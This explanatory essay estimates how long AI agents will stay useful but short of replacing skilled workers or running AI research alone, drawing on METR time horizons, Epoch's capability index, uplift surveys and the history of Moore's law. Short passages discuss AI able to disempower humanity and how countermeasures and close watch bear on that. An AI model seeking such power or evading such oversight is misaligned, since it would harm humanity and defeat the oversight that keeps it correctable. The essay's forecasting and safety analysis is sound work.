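# How Long a Window of Useful but Limited AI Agents Should Forecasters Expect

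## What is the window, and where are we in it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code, looking things up, checking the result and trying again. Companies already pay for agents and get valuable work from them, especially in software. But agents cannot yet replace skilled people across whole jobs or run AI research alone. The window is the period when agents are useful but still have both of these limits. It opened recently, and forecasters disagree by years about when it will close.

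The length of the window matters to anyone whose plans take years. A safety researcher who expects it to close in 2027 should pick projects that finish in months, while a colleague who expects it to last into the 2030s can train students and work on theory. A legislature may spend two years on a law for agents that assist people and find, when the law takes effect, that agents can work without them. A student who starts a four-year degree now has to guess what the job market will be like in 2030.

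### When the window opened

Early 2025 is the obvious candidate for the start of the window, because that is when people could first buy general-purpose agents from the leading companies. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February with a preview of Claude Code, an agent for programmers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents could not yet reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

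Agents at the end of 2025 fit the word "useful" better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and on METR's software tasks it succeeded about half the time at work that takes a human expert 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6 followed ten weeks later, and METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take that estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement could have been very small. Better evidence comes from what people got agents to build, and Cotra pointed to a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a giant game, all well-specified jobs that would take one person many weeks or months. METR has also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times faster from October 2025 than before,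 though it could not determine the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The window has been open for almost two years if it began in January 2025, or one year if it began in November 2025. The choice of endpoint matters far more than this choice of start date, which changes the window's total length by ten months but doesn't affect how much time is left.

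### Four events that could count as the end

Three of the usual endpoints come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and they form a rough progression.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with an AC could still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may well do better than either alone. An AC also only writes software, so somebody still has to decide what software the research needs.

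Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, applies the same kind of comparison to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. SAR mostly adds research taste to AC, or skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. A laboratory with AC but without SAR has something like an unlimited supply of programmers, but still only the same few people who know which experiments are worth running.

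Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work. SAR can come first, because an AI that beats every machine-learning researcher might not be able to run a court case or a hospital department. The gap might be short, since an AI that does research better than people can work on closing it. Lifland and colleagues still give the two events different odds. They expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

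AI able to disempower humanity is not a step on this ladder, because whether an AI has that power depends partly on what people have done to prevent it. An AI with superb hacking skills but a poor grasp of tax law might be dangerous before it is TED-AI. An AI that outdoes every expert might be TED-AI and still have no way to take over if it runs only in well-guarded data centers under close watch.

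Strictly speaking, the window closes when AI passes either of two limits, one on research and one on jobs. SAR passes the limit on research, and TED-AI passes the limit on jobs. AC passes neither, although software engineers might reasonably say it closes the window for them. So "the window closes in 2027" can be right about AC and wrong by years about TED-AI, and two people who agree about the technology can argue over that claim without noticing that they mean different milestones.

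### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In an essay on using AI labor to make AI safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the period before AI could disempower humanity. He calls part of this period the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and defines it by two conditions. Frontier AI must be capable enough to radically improve how humanity handles AI safety, if people can elicit that capability. It must also be unable to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

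He uses "humanity's handling of the problem" to mean the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, judge how much risk a given development carries, and hold development back when safety requires it. The application he cares about most is automated alignment research, in which AI systems would propose ideas about shaping the motives of other AI systems, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI could also make the world's software harder to hack, watch for rogue systems, or help rival states verify an agreement.

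The sweet spot overlaps with the window but starts later, because an agent that fixes bugs is useful without radically improving safety. It may also end later, because strong enough countermeasures might still prevent an AI that could run research alone from taking over. The sweet spot may not exist at all if AI becomes able to disempower people before it becomes radically useful for safety. People can widen it by improving their countermeasures, and AI labor can help with that.

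Carlsmith suggests that if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, the best time to slow down is inside the sweet spot, when each month of delay adds a month of very productive AI labor at lower risk. Before then, mostly human labor would do the safety work, and a later slowdown would mean working with systems already in a position to take over. He notes that the amount of restraint may not be fixed, since early practice at coordination could make later coordination easier, and he thinks people are right to be skeptical of a plan to race to the brink and then brake.

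He also did not think it clear that humanity would benefit from a sweet spot at all, "and especially not, for long." An AI good enough to transform safety research is probably good enough to speed up capabilities research too, and each gain in capabilities provides better AI labor for the next. Unless safety work benefits comparably from that labor, or developers hold back, the frontier soon moves past the sweet spot. This argument does not include a rate of progress, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate the window's length in months. It does imply that the length depends partly on what people choose to do.

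### Measuring progress in human working time

Most of the forecasting argument relies on two scales. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed one of them, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January to 228 tasks, of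 which 31 take eight hours or longer. An agent attempts each task six times, and automatic checks determine whether each attempt succeeded.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The method, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out, is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length. Written out, the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

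where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The value of h is the 50% horizon, and the length at which p equals 0.8 is the 80% horizon.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers fix k at about 0.8. The curve then implies that GPT-5 would complete a one-hour task about two times in three and an eight-hour task about one time in four. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of half a minute. That figure is only an illustration, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would change the result considerably. Still, the shorter horizons are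 more relevant to anyone who needs a dependable agent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. On tasks it completes, the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. It can't necessarily do any two hours of a professional's work, because METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and most real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An AI with an eight-hour horizon could therefore still be unable to do a person's job.

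The human timings are the weakest part of the calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for the uncertainty in those timings. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or twenty-three. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The speed of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which would affect the speed.

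### Measuring progress across many benchmarks

The other scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, addresses the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy. Once every good model scores 95% on a test, the test can no longer separate them, and researchers move to a harder one that the older models never took.

The remedy is similar to how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. The statistical model gives each AI an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. It predicts the score from the gap between ability and difficulty, and when the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. A computer then searches for the values of all three that best fit the known scores.

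For example, suppose two benchmarks have the same steepness, but the easy one has difficulty −2 and the hard one +2. A model of ability 0 would score about 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, while a model of ability 2 would score about 98% and 50%. Because both models were tested on both benchmarks, the fit can estimate the difference in difficulty. If a newer model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%, its ability must be about 4, and it can be compared on the same scale with models tested only on the easy one.

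The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's fit. Individual scores are less precise than this trend. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress.

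Neither scale has equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no known unit of AI capability works like a degree Celsius, where one more always means the same amount more, and that a small step in a measured score can correspond to a large step in ability, or the reverse. A straight line on the ECI, or a steady doubling of time horizons, is a pattern in measurements. Working out how many points or doublings away a given endpoint lies is a separate and harder problem.

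### The position in December 2026

Agents have improved a great deal on both scales since the window opened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks to METR's suite in November, and recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes that figure from The Information and notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates, so no one should be more precise than "about a week." On the ECI, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same soon after. Fable 5.2's score is 24 points above GPT-5's, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

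AI agents are still becoming more useful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them to either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it didn't compare either model with working alone.

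TED-AI, which would outdo top experts at virtually everything, has clearly not arrived yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

SAR has very probably not arrived either. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought, with stated uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit that summary, and the observations date from September 23, which makes them a little old for a field moving this fast. METR's November tests of judgment also suggest that SAR has not arrived. AI models designed evaluations for METR's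 staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AC is the doubtful case because its definition depends on what a company would give up if forced to choose, which no benchmark measures. Lifland and colleagues list "near-AC" coding among their leading explanations for a recent acceleration that their model failed to predict, which suggests they think AC is close but not yet here.

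The evidence on disempowerment is the most indirect. Testing a model alone cannot show whether it could disempower people, because that also depends on the countermeasures around it. The main reason to think this capability is still ahead is that the best agents still fail at ordinary professional work, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI could be dangerous without being good at every job.

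## How does a trend become a length of time?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: the current level, the level that counts as the endpoint, and the doubling time. If growth stays exponential, then

time remaining = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two levels. A target eight times the current level is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At six months per doubling, that is 18 months.

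### From a working week to a working year

If today's 50% time horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, in line with METR's November update, and the endpoint is 2,000 hours, or one working year, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 50. That takes about 5.6 doublings, since log2(50) is about 5.6.

Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, citing The Information. At that pace, the work-year is about 20 months from December 2026, in August 2028. Cotra described a slower pace from 2019 through 2025, with a little less than two doublings a year, or roughly seven months each. At seven months per doubling, the work-year is 40 months away, in the spring of 2030.

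The table shows the same calculation for a work-month and for ten work-years. The figures in its last column are based on doubling times that get shorter, an assumption the next part explains.

| Horizon taken as the endpoint | Doublings from 40 hours | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
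| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months | 16 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months | 22 months |

At the faster pace, the choice of endpoint alone changes the answer from 7 months to 32. A forecaster also has to argue that an AI with a given horizon would pass the AC, SAR or TED-AI milestone, and that argument is imprecise. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

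It is also unclear what a year-long task is. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks. Much of a person's working year may consist of shorter tasks in this sense. An AI with a horizon well under a year might then be able to replace that person, provided it could also decide which task to do next.

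Errors in the current level have a limited effect on the length of time, which depends on the logarithm of that level. The factor-of-2.3 error that ErnestScribbler considered equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would bring every endpoint closer by two months at most.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast date. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If today's models have the same ratio, reaching a one-year horizon at 80% takes about two and a half more doublings, or nine more months, than reaching it at 50%. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels, so the stricter standard doesn't change the slope much.

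*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) proposes a much larger correction. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and estimates that the extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times too high. A constant gap of that size would add 18 or 19 months at the faster pace, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

The estimated length of the window is proportional to the doubling time. If the doubling time is 20% longer than expected, the estimate grows by about four months when the endpoint is one work-year and by more than six months when it is ten work-years. The doubling time therefore matters most to forecasters with distant endpoints.

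### If each doubling is faster than the last

Under superexponential growth, the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

3.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

Under this formula, the 5.6 doublings needed to reach a work-year take about 16 months, four fewer than before. But as n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 36 months, so the formula implies infinitely many doublings, and therefore an infinite horizon, by month 36.

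That date depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon reaches a work-year in 18 months, only two months later, but doesn't become infinite until month 72. Data that could barely distinguish these trends before the horizon reaches a work-year would therefore leave a three-year uncertainty about when it becomes infinite.

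An AI has an infinite horizon if it succeeds at least half the time however long the task is. Skilled people may be somewhat like this. An engineer who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project too, and probably has less to learn in going from one year to two than a beginner does in going from one hour to two. If so, later doublings require fewer new skills and should come faster. An AI that matched experts at every length would have passed every finite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time cannot do by any finite date.

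The other reason to expect shorter doublings is feedback. AI that speeds up AI research brings the next improvement sooner, and that improvement speeds up the research further. The strength of this effect depends on how much of the research AI can do and on what else limits the research. For instance, chips and money might run short just as the software gets better.

### Three curves through the same points

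The data so far cover too short a period to settle whether growth is exponential. Three curves that all pass through 40 hours today illustrate this. The first is an exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time, which looks like a straight line on the usual logarithmic chart. The second is the superexponential curve above, a kind of hyperbola in which the horizon after t months is 40 × (1 − t/36)^−6.6 hours. The third is an S-curve that began with the same 3.6-month doubling time but levels off at 400 hours.

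The exponential puts the horizon a year ago at 4.0 hours, the hyperbola at 6.0 and the S-curve at 4.4. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at that time, was 4 hours 50 minutes, which is within that range. Twenty months ahead, the exponential gives about 1,900 hours, which is almost a work-year. The hyperbola gives about 8,300 hours, having passed a work-year four months earlier, and the S-curve gives about 340 hours and never reaches a work-year.

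METR compared curves fitted to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line, in which the horizon would gain the same number of minutes every year. This is good evidence about those six years but weaker evidence against a hyperbola later, because feedback from AI doing AI research could hardly have shown up before AI was doing much of it.

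METR also rejects an S-curve, since it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling. The 400-hour curve in the example is so far only 10% below the exponential it started on, a gap too small for any current measurement of time horizons to detect.

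### Ord's constant failure rate

An extrapolation is easier to trust when there is a mechanism behind the trend. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete a quarter of 80-hour tasks and an eighth of 120-hour tasks.

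The half-life is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so halving that rate doubles the horizon. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one means failing the whole task. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each subtask has even odds of finishing a task with 69 subtasks, and lowering that chance to 0.5% raises the number to 138.

For the horizon to grow exponentially, the failure rate then only has to fall by a constant percentage each month, about 17.5% for a 3.6-month doubling time. The model doesn't explain why developers would keep achieving that, but it makes the trend less mysterious, because each doubling doesn't require a new kind of ability. Ord added that the model fitted METR's suite of research-engineering tasks and that nobody knew whether it would fit others.

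GPT-5's results allow a quick check of Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. METR's fitted curve gave 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than the model implies, given how well it did on longer ones.

Later analyses found the same pattern in other models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes several that used a more flexible curve. In that curve, a shape parameter of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. One of these analyses, by Hamilton, found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord also concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate and that the rate declines during a task.

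*Within-task hazards of AI agents* disputes that reading, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and 100 hours on the easy ones. Its overall success rate drops by 25% over the first hour of task length but by less than 1% between the ninth hour and the tenth, since almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The overall hourly failure rate therefore falls, even though it stays constant for each kind of task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, which time-horizon curves can't do.

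*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, found, however, that the failure rate rises during long tasks, with performance sometimes collapsing within sixteen self-directed steps. The findings may not conflict directly with Ord's model, because the tasks were quite different and the study measured length in agent steps rather than the minutes a human would need. But they make it risky to apply his model to work unlike METR's tasks.

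The shape matters less to the forecast than this dispute suggests. If the shape parameter is 0.7, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by about 2.7. If it is 1.5, meaning that failures become more frequent as the task goes on, the same halving multiplies the horizon by 1.6. In both cases, the horizon grows exponentially if the failure rate falls by a constant percentage each year and the shape stays constant. If the shape parameter fell toward the human value of 0.37, where each halving multiplies the horizon by 6.5, the horizon would grow superexponentially even if the failure rate fell no faster than before.

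### Extrapolating uplift instead

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extrapolating a different quantity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Their simple model has three inputs, here with Kokotajlo's median estimates:

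- Present uplift is 2x, so the excess is 1.
- The excess doubles every 5 months.
- AC arrives at an uplift of 20x, when the excess is 19.

The excess therefore has to grow 19-fold. That is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

All three inputs involve judgment. For present uplift, a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo took 1.04x as something like a lower bound. METR thought those numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x. The model gives 33 months if it starts from 1.2x and 13 months if it starts from 4x.

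The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's employee surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the last survey followed the release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would distort the doubling time less than the uplift estimates themselves.

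This method's main advantage over extrapolating time horizons is that its threshold is easier to estimate. The group's full model, which also simulates how automation speeds up research, puts AC at an uplift of 32x in the median case. The group expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because the model leaves out the possibility of having AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 32x adds less than four months to the simple forecast. With time horizons, the group doesn't know which horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the horizon trend should be, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. The group expects uplift to be somewhat superexponential too, but this matters much less because only about four doublings remain.

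This method starts from a poorer estimate. METR measures time horizons by running models on tasks, but estimates of uplift rely on surveys, a study with a known bias, and the opinions of well-placed people. The method still seems better than having to guess the horizon at which AC arrives, since experiments can improve an estimate of present uplift, while nobody can yet observe that horizon.

The authors also tried anchoring their full model to company revenue. Horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, which they found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported labor uplift to SAR, a more demanding milestone, and got mid-2028. They thought an exponential might be too conservative and the self-reports too optimistic, and these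 errors would at least partly cancel.

### Does AI grow exponentially, or only the scale?

All these calculations assume that a doubling of the time horizon is a meaningful measure of progress, but capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that the same models that show exponential growth in time horizons show nearly linear growth on the ECI. Even within METR's data, the exponential comes from the choice of scale. Lewis points out that models' raw scores on the task suite rise fairly steadily, and that each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

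Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was about two and a half times Opus 4.5's. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the ten weeks between those releases would have brought a larger advance than the entire previous history of AI. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may largely reflect how steeply the time people need rises with difficulty. A moderately harder problem can take a person ten or a hundred times as long, so steady progress to harder problems would look exponential when measured in human hours.

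A forecaster can reply that the date doesn't depend on the choice of units. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each horizon turns 40 hours into 5.3 and 2,000 hours into 11.0. The exponential trend then becomes a straight line that rises by one unit every 3.6 months, but it still reaches the work-year in 20 months.

The objection still applies to extrapolation, which assumes that progress will stay steady on the chosen scale beyond the last data point. Equal steps on that scale may not be equally hard, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they haven't been so far. He reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to evenly elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from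 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. An AI developer crossing the flat stretch would have gained doublings easily, and the chart would have shown a burst of progress. Nobody has enough tasks with reliable human times to know whether difficulty flattens again, or rises steeply, between a working week and a working year.

A forecaster can pick a scale on which past progress was steady, run hindcasts to check whether extrapolating on it would have worked, and repeat the forecast on a second scale. Uplift is a useful second scale because time saved on real work matters regardless of how well it measures general capability.

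The objection also changes the debate about superexponential growth. An AI that matched experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon but could still have a finite ECI score. A forecaster can therefore expect time horizons to grow superexponentially while the ECI keeps rising at the same rate.

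## How accurate have Moore's-law-style forecasts been?

Extrapolating a trend gives the right date only if the trend keeps its pace until then. Moore's law is the best-known technology trend that lasted for decades, but its pace halved ten years after Gordon Moore first described it.

### Moore's two forecasts

Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. At any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* and found that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He later recalled that he had "blindly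 extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

Moore's forecast was quite accurate, which is impressive because an error in the pace compounds over ten doublings. If each doubling had taken 10% longer, the 1975 figure would have been almost a factor of two lower. Moore had only five data points, and the last was for a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

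Mollick (2006), a history of the law, gives reasons to discount this success a little. Moore's 1975 chart had no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any chips from those years came close to the potential limit of complexity, and Mollick notes that including them would have put points below the line. The 1975 point was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory chip, a technology that Mollick says was not yet on the market.

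In the speech *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in chip complexity since 1959, a factor of about 65,000, into its sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for the first two sources to slow down. But CCD chips already packed components almost as tightly as possible, so he thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled complexity about every 21 months.

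Moore forecast the new pace correctly, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disrupted them, so the slowdown began almost at once and chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

A forecaster who ignored the revision would have made a much larger error. Doubling every year from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 67 million in 1985, but doubling every two years doesn't reach that number until 1995. Because the trend had held well for ten years, this forecaster would have expected to reach 67 million components in another ten, when it took about twenty.

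The two-year pace lasted much longer. Mollick fitted a trend to the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of 26 months. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* says that a doubling time of about 24 months stayed accurate for some 40 years. Mollick argues that the law looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing its meaning. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, became a rule about the densest memory chips, and later covered processor speed too. Companies also planned their products around the law, which helped make it come true.

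The pace slowed again in the early 2010s. By then, the features on a chip were much smaller than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and manufacturers needed several passes to print a single layer. In 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company was taking closer to two and a half years per generation than two.

### Transistor counts, clock speed and cost

Most people who relied on Moore's law wanted faster or cheaper computers, and transistor counts were only a rough guide to either. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, doubled about every two years between Intel's 25-megahertz 486 in 1989 and its 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, then nearly stopped rising. Another twenty years at the old pace would have produced clock speeds of almost 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 ran at about 6.

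Heat ended the rapid rise in processor clock speeds around 2005. Until then, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could pack them more tightly and switch them faster without making the chip hotter. Lowering the voltage further would have made the transistors leak too much current. Designers kept adding transistors but used them for extra processor cores, which speed up only the work that a program can divide among them.

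The cost per transistor kept falling after clock speeds stalled, but it is less clear when that decline weakened. Several industry analysts thought the cost stopped falling after the 28-nanometer generation of the early 2010s, while Intel said its own costs were still falling.

Transistor counts on the largest chips have stayed closest to the old trend. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor had about 104 billion in 2024. The count doubled every 25 months on average, although part of the growth came from making chips bigger.

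A 2004 forecast that chips would keep improving at the same rate was roughly right about transistor counts for the next two decades but far off about clock speed. AI forecasters run a similar risk when they use one measure, such as time horizons, to predict another, such as the ability to replace a worker.

### Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies

A single famous trend is weak evidence about trends in general, partly because Moore's law would not be famous if it had failed early. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the same kind of forecast on many technologies. They started with 66 series of costs or prices, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. These included transistors, hard disks, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk, beer and many industrial chemicals.

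They then ran hindcasts. For each technology, they picked a past year and used only the previous six years of data to forecast the cost in every later year on record, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

The forecasting rule was to take six years of data, average the five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and assume that average would continue. The logarithm was used because it turns a constant percentage fall in cost into a constant yearly step.

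Their model of the underlying process is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock that differs from year to year. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size.

Forecasters usually extrapolate by fitting a straight line and treating departures from it as temporary, so after an unusually good year they expect costs to return to the line soon. In a random walk, the gain from a good year is permanent, and the next year's change starts from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk model made more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

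### Why a short history is costly

The random walk also provides a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and looks τ years ahead. The error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks

The formula for its size follows in three steps:

1. Each future shock has variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ.
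2. The estimated drift is the average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. A mistake about the drift repeats every year, which multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². This part contributes K²τ²/m.
3. The past shocks that distorted the estimated drift are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, represents unforeseeable events and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, represents uncertainty about the trend itself. It is small at first but grows with the square of the forecast horizon, and the two terms are equal when τ equals m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period covered by the data, most of the variance comes from not knowing the trend.

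The table shows this for a volatility of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. A typical error is one standard deviation, written as a factor, so 2.3 means the actual cost could easily be 2.3 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 2.3.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
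| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A long history hardly improves next year's forecast but makes a large difference to one that looks twenty years ahead.

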